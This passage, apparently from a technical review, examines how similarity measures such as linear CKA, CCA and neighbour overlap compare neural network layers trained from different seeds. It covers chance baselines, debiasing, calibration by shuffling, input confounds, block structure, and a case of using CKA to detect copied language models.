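Kornblith and colleagues also trained networks with different numbers of channels per layer, using ten random starts. As the layers became wider, CKA between seeds approached 1, and the early layers reached their highest similarity at smaller widths than the later ones. Brown and colleagues found that the correlation between paired neurons hardly changed with width, so widening networks seems to make the geometry of their representations more similar without making individual neurons match better.

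Some of this agreement would appear even without training. To see why, consider two untrained first layers with p neurons each, random normally distributed weights and no nonlinear function. Treat each small patch of an image as a separate example. Every entry of the Gram matrix is a sum over neurons, so the random differences between neurons average out as the layer gets wider. The expected similarity is roughly

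linear CKA ≈ p/(p + d + 1)

where d is the participation ratio of the patches. A 3 × 3 patch of a colour image consists of 27 numbers, so d is at most 27. At that value, the score is 0.36 with 16 neurons, 0.70 with 64 and 0.90 with 256. The patches seen by the first layer have 27 numbers however wide the network is, but those seen by a later layer have more numbers as the layer before it widens. This may be part of the reason why early layers reach their highest similarity first.

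Morcos and colleagues checked how much of the effect was there before training. They trained groups of five networks on CIFAR-10 at 13 widths, from a quarter of the standard width to seven times it, and computed PWCCA distances at the final layer. The distance fell from about 0.47 in the narrowest trained networks to 0.28 in the widest. In untrained networks it fell only from 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the effect seems to come from training.

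The full untrained layers may have been more alike than the distances suggest, however, because the researchers used only a random sample of 128 filters from every network to keep the comparisons fair. Such a sample cannot show the averaging over thousands of filters in the full layer. The CKA scores of Kornblith and colleagues did not have this limit on width, so they could include more of the averaging.

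### Why the correlation with accuracy is not evidence of a cause

Across these groups of networks, the correlation between PWCCA distance and test accuracy was −0.96, so groups with more similar networks classified new images more accurately. Morcos and colleagues computed the distances from training images and suggested that these distances might predict test accuracy without a separate validation set. They also asked whether encouraging networks to be similar during training could improve performance.

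The correlation cannot show that similarity affects accuracy, because the groups differed in width. Wider networks were both more accurate and more similar to one another, so width could produce the whole correlation. Even if all networks of a given width had exactly the same accuracy, however similar they were, the correlation across widths could still be −0.96.

A better test would keep the width fixed and ask whether more similar networks are also more accurate. The closest evidence gives little reason to expect this. When Ding and colleagues compared image classifiers that differed only in seed, the distance between two networks was almost unrelated to the difference in their accuracy on corrupted images. Umar and Laio found cases in which the better-aligned networks generalised worse. PWCCA distance may still help to choose between widths, a much narrower use than predicting the accuracy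 of any network.

### Five clusters among 200 networks

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can affect a layer's representations more than the random initialisation does. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with different initialisations and learning rates, then measured the distance between the eighth-layer representations of every pair. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to their learning rates, and one cluster was very different from the other four. All the networks had similar training loss, and many had similar test accuracy.

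The clusters also matched groups that an earlier study had found by deleting more and more filters and recording how quickly performance fell, so they are unlikely to be an artefact of CCA. A high similarity score between seeds trained at one learning rate may therefore show only that they found the solution this rate favours, and the same network trained at another rate may reach a different one.

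### Residual connections and sublayers

Two layers at almost the same depth can have very different similarity scores if they have different roles. In a residual network, each block of layers computes a change and adds it to its own input. Kornblith and colleagues compared all the layers of one 62-layer residual network and found a grid pattern. Activations recorded after an addition were similar to those after other additions, but activations from inside the blocks were not.

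The addition itself can explain this. Suppose a block receives activations with columns 10u₁ and 0, using the patterns from the earlier example, and adds a change with columns 0 and 3u₂. Linear CKA between the activations before and after the addition is 0.996, because the large first column is unchanged. CKA between the block's input and the change it computes is 0. Similarity along the residual path can therefore be high even when each block does something quite different. The grid also compares layers within a single network, so it is not evidence that networks trained from different seeds learn similar representations.

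Kornblith and colleagues compared translation transformers trained from ten seeds. The encoders alternate between attention sublayers and feed-forward sublayers, which process each word separately. The outputs of attention sublayers were more similar to those of other attention sublayers than to those of feed-forward sublayers, and the outputs of feed-forward sublayers were likewise more similar to one another. Some of the similarity between seeds therefore comes from the type of operation, regardless of what a particular sublayer has learned.

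Linear CKA showed the same alternating pattern earlier in each sublayer, after the learned rescaling of the channels but before the main operation. CCA and the other measures did not show it there.

### Language models trained from several seeds

More recent comparisons of language models support the finding that early layers depend little on the training data, as Parra's results at block 0 show. However, they don't support a general rule that agreement between seeds declines with depth, because the depth at which agreement is highest varies with which part of the model researchers compare and how they compare it.

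Bali and colleagues made the largest of these comparisons. They trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, with 50 seeds for each configuration of two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each with 12. Their main subject was the attention heads. For a given text, a head produces a table of how much each word draws on every earlier word. These tables have the same rows and columns in every seed, so no rotation is needed to compare them. The researchers calculated a head's stability in three steps:

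1. Compute the cosine similarity between the head's attention table and that of every head in the same layer of another seed, averaged over 100 prompts.
2. Keep the score of the best match.
3. Average the best scores over all the other seeds.

Early and late layers were the most stable. In an eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. In the models with eight or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through. When heads could match those in any layer, most still matched one at a similar depth, but the matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out.

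Part of this dip may come from the method. Bali and colleagues also found that heads within the same layer resembled one another most in the early and late layers and least in the middle. When a layer's heads are similar, any of several heads in a network trained from another seed can provide a good match, whereas a distinctive head matches well only if the other network has its particular counterpart. The low scores therefore show that middle-layer heads are harder to match, but not necessarily that training reproduces the layer's overall function less reliably.

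The residual stream was more stable across seeds than the heads that write to it. But the researchers measured the stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, and scores on such different scales are hard to compare. Their comparison of training methods avoids this problem because it uses the same score throughout. Switching from the Adam optimiser to AdamW, which applies weight decay differently, made heads more stable in the deeper models while hardly changing how well the models predicted text.

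Other studies found different patterns with depth:

- *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared different language models by their nearest neighbours on web text, and found about the same similarity at every depth. The paper contrasts this with a 2020 study by Wu and colleagues in which earlier layers were more alike.
- *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) compared models trained on synthetic tasks with three seeds each. CKA rose from layer 3 to layers 4 to 6, though two seeds trained on the same task could still differ considerably. Training on several tasks at once made the seeds more alike.
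- In the nine Pythia models that McCann aligned by rotation, one seed's sparse autoencoder reconstructed another's activations best in the middle of the stream and worst at its start. The match between individual features was poorest at the last point, just before the output weights.

These results are compatible because they concern different objects. Two models trained from different seeds can have residual streams with much the same geometry even if the attention heads that contribute to those streams divide the computation differently. The residual stream also carries the output of early layers forward, which may keep similarity between seeds high at depths where it fell in the older convolutional networks, which lacked such connections.

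The scores for the later blocks of Parra's models also show why a high number needs a comparison with untrained networks:

| Training text | CKA between seeds, blocks 4–11 | Participation ratio, block 11 |
|---|---|---|
| English stories | 0.90 | 23.9 |
| Machine code | 0.86 | 2.9 |
| C | 0.81 | 28.6 |
| Python | 0.71 | 40.6 |
| Assembly code | 0.69 | 18.5 |
| None (untrained) | 0.67 | 61.8 |

Two models trained on assembly code were hardly more alike than two untrained ones. The machine-code models scored nearly as high as the English models, but their variance lay in only about three directions, so there was much less to match. Parra concludes that the models' similarity across seeds, the number of directions they use and their resemblance to human brain activity are separate properties. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) used CKA to compare language models from 30 seeds layer by layer, and similarly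 warns that the score does not identify which features the models share.

The largest public collections of models trained from different seeds have so far been more useful for studying what information models contain than for finding which layers contain it. van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, on the Pythia seeds. The results were similar across seeds, but each probe used a weighted mixture of all the layers, so the results cannot be used to determine at which depth the models are similar. An older collection, the MultiBERTs, has 25 BERT models from different seeds, but intermediate versions exist for only five of the runs, which limits its use for studying when the layers stabilise during training.

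Late layers may differ between seeds partly because training stopped before they had settled. Raghu and colleagues found that the early layers of image networks reach their final form first, and Morcos and colleagues found the same order in recurrent language models. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) followed three sizes of Pythia through training, using dictionaries fitted to each layer's activations. Only the first two layers had settled before training ended, and deeper layers were still changing more.

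## How high unrelated networks score: sample size, width and shared inputs

Two unrelated layers can score above 0.8 on linear CKA if they have many neurons and are compared on few examples. A score between layers from two seeds therefore needs a baseline, which is the score of unrelated layers on the same measure. The baseline depends on the measure, the number of examples n, the number of neurons p and how evenly a layer's variance is spread over its directions.

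### The lowest score CCA can give

The example layers X, Y and Z are compared on four inputs, so centring leaves three free dimensions, and the two neurons of each layer span a plane in that space. Any two planes through the origin share at least a line, so some combination of neurons in one layer matches a combination in the other perfectly, whatever the networks have learned. The first canonical correlation is therefore always 1, and mean CCA cannot fall below 0.5. X and Y scored this minimum, as did X and Z. Two planes chosen at random would average 0.75.

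Two layers of p neurons, compared on n examples, have at least 2p − (n − 1) perfect canonical correlations whenever that number is positive. With 512 neurons per layer and 1,000 examples, at least 25 of the 512 correlations are exactly 1. If each layer has n − 1 linearly independent neurons, all the correlations are exactly 1, as in the theorem about very wide layers.

The average is also easy to find. A random direction in a space of n − 1 dimensions has, on average, a fraction p/(n − 1) of its squared length inside any given p-dimensional subspace. For random layers, the expected mean squared correlation is therefore

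chance mean squared CCA = p/(n − 1)

where p is the width of the wider layer. For 512 neurons this is 0.51 with 1,000 examples and 0.05 with 10,000. The unsquared mean is higher, at about 0.19 with 10,000 examples, because squaring shrinks small correlations.

PWCCA also has this problem. Gröger, Wen and Brbić ran simulations with random data for *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and found that PWCCA came close to its maximum once the width reached the number of examples. SVCCA hardly changed with width, because their version kept a fixed number of components. The usual rule of keeping 99 per cent of the variance would protect less against inflated scores, because reaching that threshold with random data takes nearly all the components.

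### The chance level of linear CKA

For linear CKA, suppose that X and Y are independent layers of p neurons, and that every activation is a separate draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score divides ‖YᵀX‖² by ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖, and the average size of each part follows from counting entries:

1. YᵀX has p² entries. Each is a sum of n products of independent draws, and its square averages n. The numerator therefore averages p²n.
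2. XᵀX has p diagonal entries. Each is a sum of n squared draws, and its square averages n² + 2n.
3. The other p(p − 1) entries of XᵀX have squares that average n. Adding the two kinds gives an average of pn(n + p + 1) for ‖XᵀX‖², and the same for ‖YᵀY‖².

Dividing the averages gives

chance linear CKA ≈ p²n / (pn(n + p + 1)) = p/(n + p + 1)

Centring replaces n with n − 1, which makes little difference. For layers of different widths, the formula becomes the geometric mean of the two layers' values of p/(n + p + 1). Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) give this version in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. It comes from earlier work on the RV coefficient, an older name for linear CKA.

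| Neurons | Examples | Chance linear CKA | Chance mean squared CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 4,096 | 500 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Unrelated layers of width 4,096 would score 0.89 on a test set of 500 sentences if their activations were random. That width is common in language models, and 500 sentences may seem a reasonable test set.

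Real layers have a lower baseline because a few directions usually hold most of their variance. To find it, imagine shuffling the order of the inputs in one layer, which breaks every link between the two. Averaged over all orders, the squared overlap (aᵢ · bⱼ)² between any component of X and any component of Y is 1/(n − 1). Substituting this into the formula that writes CKA as a sum over components gives

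chance linear CKA = √(d_X d_Y)/(n − 1)

where d_X and d_Y are the participation ratios of the two layers on those examples. Shi and colleagues also show that the baseline grows with the participation ratio. A participation ratio cannot exceed the number of neurons, so for layers of equal width, CKA's baseline is never higher than that of mean squared CCA, and it is usually much lower.

This supports one of the main results in favour of agreement between seeds. In Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test, the baseline for mean squared CCA was 0.33 in comparisons with the widest layers. The baseline for CKA could not exceed 0.33 and was probably far lower.

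Width also distorts the scores of layers that do share something. Gröger and colleagues analysed two Gaussian layers that mix a common signal with separate noise, and proved that linear CKA approaches 1 as the layers widen, however weak the signal. For finite widths, their model gives approximately

measured CKA ≈ c + (1 − c) × true CKA

where c is the chance level and the true CKA is the value with unlimited examples. With 4,096 neurons and 500 examples, a true score of 0.25 becomes 0.92 and a true score of 0.5 becomes 0.95. A large difference between two pairs of networks can therefore look negligible.

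### Debiased CKA

The chance score for random layers comes entirely from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry is the inner product of an input's activation vector with itself, which is about p in both layers. Multiplying the two diagonals entry by entry and summing the n products gives the expected numerator, about p²n. Off-diagonal products are as often negative as positive, so they cancel on average.

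Debiased CKA removes this contribution because its estimator, HSIC₁, sets both diagonals to zero. The usual mean subtraction doesn't work without the diagonals, so the estimator's other two terms correct for this.

Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 examples and 1,024 columns with other random matrices of up to 250,000 columns. By their formula, the CKA score expected by chance is 0.07 when the second matrix has 10 columns, 0.50 when it has 1,024 and 0.71 when it has 250,000. In the simulation, ordinary CKA rose as predicted, while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

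They then compared two image networks with brain scans of three people looking at 720 pictures. Shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the pictures barely lowered ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA fell to zero for the shuffled scans and stayed slightly above zero for the correctly ordered ones. Only the debiased scores showed the known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers.

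Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA partly detects structure typical of brain recordings, because shuffled scans scored differently from random numbers. A simpler explanation is that the two have different participation ratios. Shuffling leaves the participation ratio unchanged, so shuffled scans have the same baseline as real scans. Random numbers spread their variance more evenly, which gives them a higher baseline.

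Debiasing corrects only for the limited number of examples. It does not correct for choosing the best score among many layers or remove similarity that comes from the inputs. Even the correction for sample size is approximate, because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues proposed a correction that works for any similarity measure and needs no formula for the baseline:

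1. Compute the score s for the two layers.
2. Shuffle the rows of one activation matrix at random and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Put all the scores together, including s, and find the threshold τ that 95 per cent of them do not exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

The last step undoes the compression described above. If τ were exactly the chance level c, the calibrated score would equal the true CKA. Because τ is slightly higher than the average chance score, the calibrated score tends to underestimate the true CKA. In their simulations, it closely matched debiased CKA. For linear CKA, the procedure also takes little compute, because shuffling only rearranges the entries of an existing Gram matrix.

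Shuffling the four inputs in the example gives 24 possible orders. In a third of them, the strong pattern of Y again coincides with the strong pattern of X, and linear CKA is at least 0.9999. The high score for X and Y would therefore arise by chance one time in three, so it is weak evidence of similarity.

Shuffling assumes that any order of the examples would be equally plausible if the layers were unrelated. This fails for recordings over time, because neighbouring moments resemble each other. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), a study of models trained on electrical recordings of the brain, instead slides one whole sequence against the other, which keeps neighbours together and gives a stricter test. Gröger and colleagues say that grouped examples also need restricted shuffles. The same problem arises in image networks when researchers treat each position in an image as a separate example,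 so the shuffle should then move whole images.

### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers who do not know which layers correspond often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. The more pairs they compare, the higher that score tends to be by chance. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about one standard deviation above the average for two networks of two layers (4 pairs) and about four standard deviations above it for two networks of 128 layers (16,384 pairs). Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is still greater for deeper networks.

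To remove this inflation, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer of one network, compare all the layer pairs again and record the highest score. They repeat this many times and set the threshold from the distribution of those maxima. In their simulations, some inflation remained when they calibrated each pair separately and then took the highest result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same procedure, with one shuffle for all layers.

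Shi and colleagues object that this can reverse the order of two pairs of models. Suppose the best layer pair in two small models scores 0.50, and none of their layer pairs has a chance level above 0.1, so the calibrated score is about 0.44. Two larger models have a best score of 0.55, also from layers with a chance level of 0.1, but another of their layer pairs has a chance level of 0.4. The maximum after shuffling will usually come from that other pair, so the threshold is about 0.4 and the calibrated score is 0.25. The larger models now rank below the small ones because of layers that did not produce their best score.

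Neighbour overlap avoids this difficulty. If two layers are unrelated, the expected share of common neighbours is k/(n − 1), whatever their widths. With k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 examples, that is about 0.01.

### Which claims of convergence survived

Gröger and colleagues developed the method to test the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even when one model processes images and the other text. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, and took each pair's highest score over all combinations of layers. They then correlated that score with the language model's capability, before and after calibration. The Procrustes result comes from a smaller set of 48 model pairs.

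| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All 204 pairs were more similar than chance, by both CKA and neighbour overlap, but most of the evidence that CKA rises with capability disappeared. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. The result for debiased CKA supports this most clearly, because the other correlation, 0.45, is still above zero. Debiasing had already corrected each layer pair for width, so the fall from 0.65 to −0.01 probably comes mainly from correcting for the search over layers. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to neighbour overlap.

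Networks that differ only in their random seed have the same width and depth, so all pairs of them have similar baselines, and calibration would rarely change which pair is more similar. Calibration matters more when comparing networks of different widths. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between seeds rises as networks widen, and the baseline can rise with width too.

### Why CKA has no unbiased estimator

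Debiased CKA treats the recorded neurons as the whole layer, which is reasonable for measuring how similar two particular networks are. But researchers may want to know whether the neurons of networks trained from different seeds come from the same distribution, or may record only some of the neurons, like Morcos and colleagues, who sampled 128 filters from each network. In both cases the neurons are a sample, as the inputs are, and this biases CKA downwards.

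Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, give the size of the effect. With p neurons from each of two populations, linear CKA is roughly the true value divided by

√((1 + d_X/p)(1 + d_Y/p))

where d_X and d_Y are here the participation ratios of the full populations. If both are 50 and the researchers record 100 neurons from each, two samples from the same population score about 0.67 instead of 1.

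Because of the two biases, the same score can be too high or too low, depending on what is treated as a sample. The random layers with 4,096 neurons and 500 examples, for instance, score 0.89. If the neurons are fixed and the examples are a sample, the true CKA is 0, so 0.89 is far too high. If the examples are fixed and both layers sample their neurons from one population, in which every input is equally unrelated to every other, the true CKA is 1, so 0.89 is too low. Researchers can't decide which interpretation is right from the activations, because it depends on what they want to generalise to.

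Better formulas can reduce the bias from sampling neurons, but Xiong and colleagues prove that no formula can remove it from CKA in every case. Their proof uses two populations of neurons and two uncorrelated response patterns of equal strength, A and B. Every neuron in the first population has pattern A. A neuron in the second has pattern A with probability q and pattern B otherwise. The true score is

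CKA = q/√(q² + (1 − q)²)

When researchers record a fixed number of neurons from the second population, their only information about q is how many have pattern A. The probability of each possible count is a polynomial in q, so the average value of any estimator is also a polynomial in q. CKA is not, so no estimator of it can be right on average over a whole range of q. For the same reason, there is no unbiased estimator of the squared Procrustes distance, which is 2 − 2√q in this example.

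Xiong and colleagues therefore studied a quantity without a ratio or a square root. The centred kernel distance (CKD) between two layers satisfies

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L)

with each Gram matrix first divided by the number of neurons. In the example, this is 1 + q² + (1 − q)² − 2q = 2(1 − q)², which is a polynomial. An unbiased estimate is twice the share of pairs of neurons from the second population in which both have pattern B. The general estimator works on the same principle. It leaves out every term that pairs an input with itself, and every term within a layer that pairs a neuron with itself.

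The error depends on the numbers of neurons and examples together. Let ε = 1/n + 1/p₁ + 1/p₂. Xiong and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate is at most

C(CKD² · ε + ε²)

where the constant C depends on how extreme the activations can be. The dimension of the inputs does not appear, so photographs need not require more examples than simple patterns. The bound also shrinks faster for two layers that are nearly alike.

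Collecting more examples without recording more neurons soon stops helping. With 100 neurons from each layer, going from 100 examples to 10,000 lowers ε from 0.03 to 0.0201. With 1,000 neurons from each layer and 1,000 examples, ε falls to 0.003. Tests on trained image networks and recordings from monkeys followed the predicted pattern, but the variance of CKA behaved differently in different settings.

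Xiong and colleagues do not recommend CKD over other measures. It changes when all of a layer's activations double, a difference most researchers would want a measure to ignore. Unlike a CKA of 0, a CKD of 0 means that two layers have the same geometry. CKD has no fixed value for unrelated layers, so a large distance still needs a baseline.

### A practical case: identifying copied models

Developers of language models sometimes need to check whether someone has copied and modified their model. One method, REEF, runs 200 questions through both models and compares their representations using CKA. It treats a high score as evidence of a common origin and a score below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether CKA can support such conclusions.

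With 200 examples (n) and 8,192 dimensions (p), two sets of random numbers had a CKA score of 0.976, which matches the formula p/(n + p + 1). Debiasing lowered the score to 0.001. The study then computed debiased CKA on 200 questions for seven pretrained models from several developers, none derived from another. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, averaging 0.69, so all of them would be classified as related under REEF's threshold.

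The same seven designs with new random weights averaged 0.46, and most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54. Training therefore added about 0.23 to the average, and the untrained models already reached about two thirds of the final score.

Tang and colleagues also compared each base model with the version its developers had trained to follow instructions. At the layer REEF uses, debiased CKA averaged 0.80 for these related pairs and 0.65 for unrelated ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped. One small Qwen model scored 0.674 with its own instruction-following version and 0.685 with a separately trained Qwen model. When networks trained from different seeds score 0.7 on debiased CKA, the score therefore need not reflect their shared design and data, because models that share neither can reach it.

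### Agreement that comes from the inputs

Tang and colleagues had debiased the score of 0.46 between models with random weights, so it cannot be an effect of the small sample. Parra's untrained language models scored even higher, at 0.67. With 243 sentences and a participation ratio of about 62, shuffling the sentences would give a score of only about 0.26. The rest most likely comes from the inputs. Two photographs with nearly the same pixels produce similar activations in almost any network, so even two untrained networks will both represent them as close together.

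Calibrating by shuffling does not correct for this agreement. Shuffling breaks the match between the two networks' inputs, so the calibrated score still treats as real any similarity that depends on both networks receiving the same photograph. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero when unrelated random networks received the same inputs, but those inputs were Gaussian noise, which has no groups of similar items for the networks to preserve.

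Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed subtracting the part of each layer's geometry that the inputs can explain. Let K⁰ be the Gram matrix of the raw inputs, such as pixel values, and K the Gram matrix of a layer. The method has three steps:

1. Find the number α that makes αK⁰ as close as possible to K, as in an ordinary linear regression.
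2. Subtract αK⁰ from K, and remove any negative eigenvalues so that the result is still a valid kernel matrix.
3. Do the same for the other layer, and compute CKA between the two adjusted matrices.

If the raw inputs in the running example varied only along the pattern u₁, the regression would remove that strong pattern from both X and Y, leaving only u₂ in X and only u₃ in Y. Their score would fall from 0.9999 to 0.

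In a demonstration with 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of two random networks scored 0.99, while those of a network trained on ImageNet and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10 scored 0.95. After the correction, the trained pair scored higher than the random pair, as expected, at 0.72 compared with 0.43. With so few images, some of the random pair's 0.43 may be due to chance.

Cui and colleagues trained five ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different initialisations. After the correction, each layer was still most similar to the layer at the same position in another network, so pixel similarity, at least in the linear form that the regression can remove, does not explain why layers match across seeds.

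They also used random networks as a baseline. They made 50 by adding strong noise to the weights of an ImageNet network, and another 50 by shuffling its weights within each layer. They compared the original ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many of these pairs scored above the 95 per cent range for pairs of random networks.

| Block of layers | CKA, noise baseline | CKA, shuffled-weight baseline | Corrected CKA, noise baseline | Corrected CKA, shuffled-weight baseline |
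|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the third block, ordinary CKA separated all the trained pairs from one kind of random network but none of them from the other kind. An untrained baseline therefore depends on how the random networks were made, and researchers need to report this. For comparisons between seeds, the natural choice is the same networks before their first training step, since they have the same architecture and distribution of starting weights.

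The regression may also remove too much. It treats everything that resembles the inputs as unlearned, but a network may keep a pattern from the pixels because the task needs it. If u₁ separated cats from ships, representing it strongly would help both X and Y with the task, and the corrected score of 0 would hide a real agreement. A comparison with untrained networks avoids that mistake because it measures how much training changed the score without having to classify each pattern as learned or unlearned.

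### The choice of test inputs

Similarity between inputs contributes to the score, so the same two networks can score differently on a different test set. In the earlier example of three cats and three ships, linear CKA between the two seeds was 0.999 on all six pictures but only 0.02 on the three cats alone, because the large difference between cats and ships no longer raises the score.

One check for this is to compute CKA within single classes, as Kornblith and colleagues did. It needs care because each class contains fewer images than the whole set, and using fewer images raises the chance level of ordinary CKA.

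*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) measured the effect with 64 pretrained vision models and 23 image datasets. The researchers computed linear CKA for every pair of models on each dataset, then tested whether pairs that scored relatively high on one dataset also did so on others. Scores changed little between datasets for pairs with very high or very low averages, and varied most for pairs in the middle of the range.

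The consistency of the scores across datasets depended mainly on the models' training objective. Relative similarities between models trained without labels carried over best, and those between models trained to classify images carried over less well. Architecture and size mattered little. These models differ in much more than their seeds, but most of the cross-seed evidence in image networks comes from classifiers, whose scores depended more on the dataset.

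The choice of dataset also affected how well CKA predicted behaviour. On datasets from a single domain, less similar models usually differed more in accuracy. On datasets that covered several domains, the relationship varied widely, and on specialised images, such as medical ones, it was consistently weak. Using more examples would not remove this dependence on the dataset. For a collection as large as ImageNet, 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately, but the estimate applied only to images of that kind.

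## Whether a few strong directions or unusual examples set the score

Linear CKA multiplies each overlap between two principal components by the variances of both, so a direction with far more variance than the rest can determine the score almost alone. Suppose half of a layer's variance lies along one direction and the other half is spread evenly over 100 more. The strong direction counts 10,000 times as much as any one weak direction, and 100 times as much as all of them together. The table compares this layer with two others that have the same variances, one sharing only the strong direction and the other only the 100 weak ones.

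| Measure | Shares the strong direction | Shares the 100 weak directions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean CCA | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Procrustes similarity here is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY after scaling both layers to a total variance of 1. Which of the three numbers is most useful depends on what the weak directions do, which the scores don't measure.

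### The directions that two seeds share

Kornblith and colleagues looked for the source of the agreement between their CIFAR-10 networks by splitting the score into contributions from individual principal components. They multiplied each principal component aᵢ of one network's layer by the Gram matrix YYᵀ of the other network's layer. If the two Gram matrices were the same, the result would point along aᵢ and its length would be the eigenvalue λᵢ. They plotted the result's actual length and the cosine of its angle to aᵢ. Multiplying these two values by λᵢ gives the component's contribution to the numerator of linear CKA.

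For the example layers X and Y, multiplying u₁ by either XXᵀ or YYᵀ gives 100u₁. Multiplying u₂ by XXᵀ gives u₂, but multiplying it by YYᵀ gives zero.

The trained networks looked much the same. The two Gram matrices had similar effects on the largest components and different effects on the others. A high CKA score between these seeds in the average-pooling layer is therefore good evidence about the ten or so directions they share, but poor evidence about the other 54. This also explains why the CKA score responded so slowly to the damage when Ding and colleagues deleted the weak components of a BERT layer.

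### Block structure in large networks

In large networks, a single direction can largely determine the CKA score. Nguyen and colleagues trained residual networks of increasing depth and width on CIFAR-10, with ten seeds for each design, and computed linear CKA between every pair of layers within each network. Small networks showed the grid pattern usual for residual networks. As the networks became deeper or wider, a long run of layers appeared that all had high CKA with one another, mostly in the last two of the three stages. The researchers called this the block structure. Wide networks without residual connections had it too.

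The block seems to arise because a network is large relative to its training data. Networks too narrow to have a block when trained on all of CIFAR-10 developed one when trained on only part of it.

Inside the block, the first principal component explains most of the variance, and it stays almost the same from layer to layer. As its share of the variance approaches 1, the other terms in the CKA formula vanish and leave

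linear CKA ≈ (a₁ · b₁)²

When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component from every layer and recomputed the scores, the block nearly disappeared. Removing it changed the scores little in small networks, where the first component accounts for a much smaller share of the variance.

The high scores within the block were not simply an error, because its layers do seem to add little. Linear classifiers trained on each layer in turn hardly improved across the block, and the researchers could delete several groups of layers from the middle stage with little loss of accuracy.

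Every seed of a large network had a block, though its size and position varied. The layers inside one seed's block were highly dissimilar to those inside another's, but layers outside the block showed some similarity across seeds. In small networks with no block, the scores between two seeds closely resembled those within a single seed.

This result seems to conflict with Kornblith and colleagues' earlier finding that CKA between seeds rises towards 1 as networks widen. Even their widest plain ten-layer networks may have been too small, relative to the data, to form a block. If so, widening networks raises CKA between seeds only until one component dominates the representations.

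### The images behind the block

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the dominant component to a small group of images. They measured how far each test image lay along that component. Most lay close to the middle, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network, but had white backgrounds in another network of the same design trained from a different seed.

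This explains how a block can be so uniform within one network and so different between two. Suppose 5 per cent of the images have blue backgrounds and another 5 per cent have white ones. One network's first component only separates the blue-background images from the rest, and the other network's only separates the white-background images. Two layers of the same network then have the same first component, and their CKA is close to 1. For two layers from different networks, the correlation between the first components is −0.05/0.95, which is about 0.003 when squared. Their CKA would be close to 0.003 even if all their other components matched.

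Nguyen and colleagues confirmed the cause in two ways. First, they removed the most dominant 10 per cent of images from the comparison, and the block vanished in all three 164-layer networks they examined. In one network, removing 1 per cent was enough. Second, they made plain images, each filled with the colour of a dominant image's top left pixel. In the network that favoured blue, plain blue images produced even larger activations than the original photographs, but plain white images did not. The other network showed the reverse.

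The preferred colour is not settled at the start of training. In a 110-layer network, the first component began to explain most of the variance after about 30 steps. The pattern of scores between layers changed little after epoch 20 of 300, but the dominant images kept changing until much later. The researchers attribute the differences between seeds to both the starting weights and the batches of images each network receives.

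The linear kernel produced the strongest blocks, but the dominant images also affected the results with cosine and RBF kernels. The cosine kernel ignores the size of the activations, but it still separates the dominant images from the others because their activations point in a similar direction. Removing those images eliminated any blocks with every kernel.

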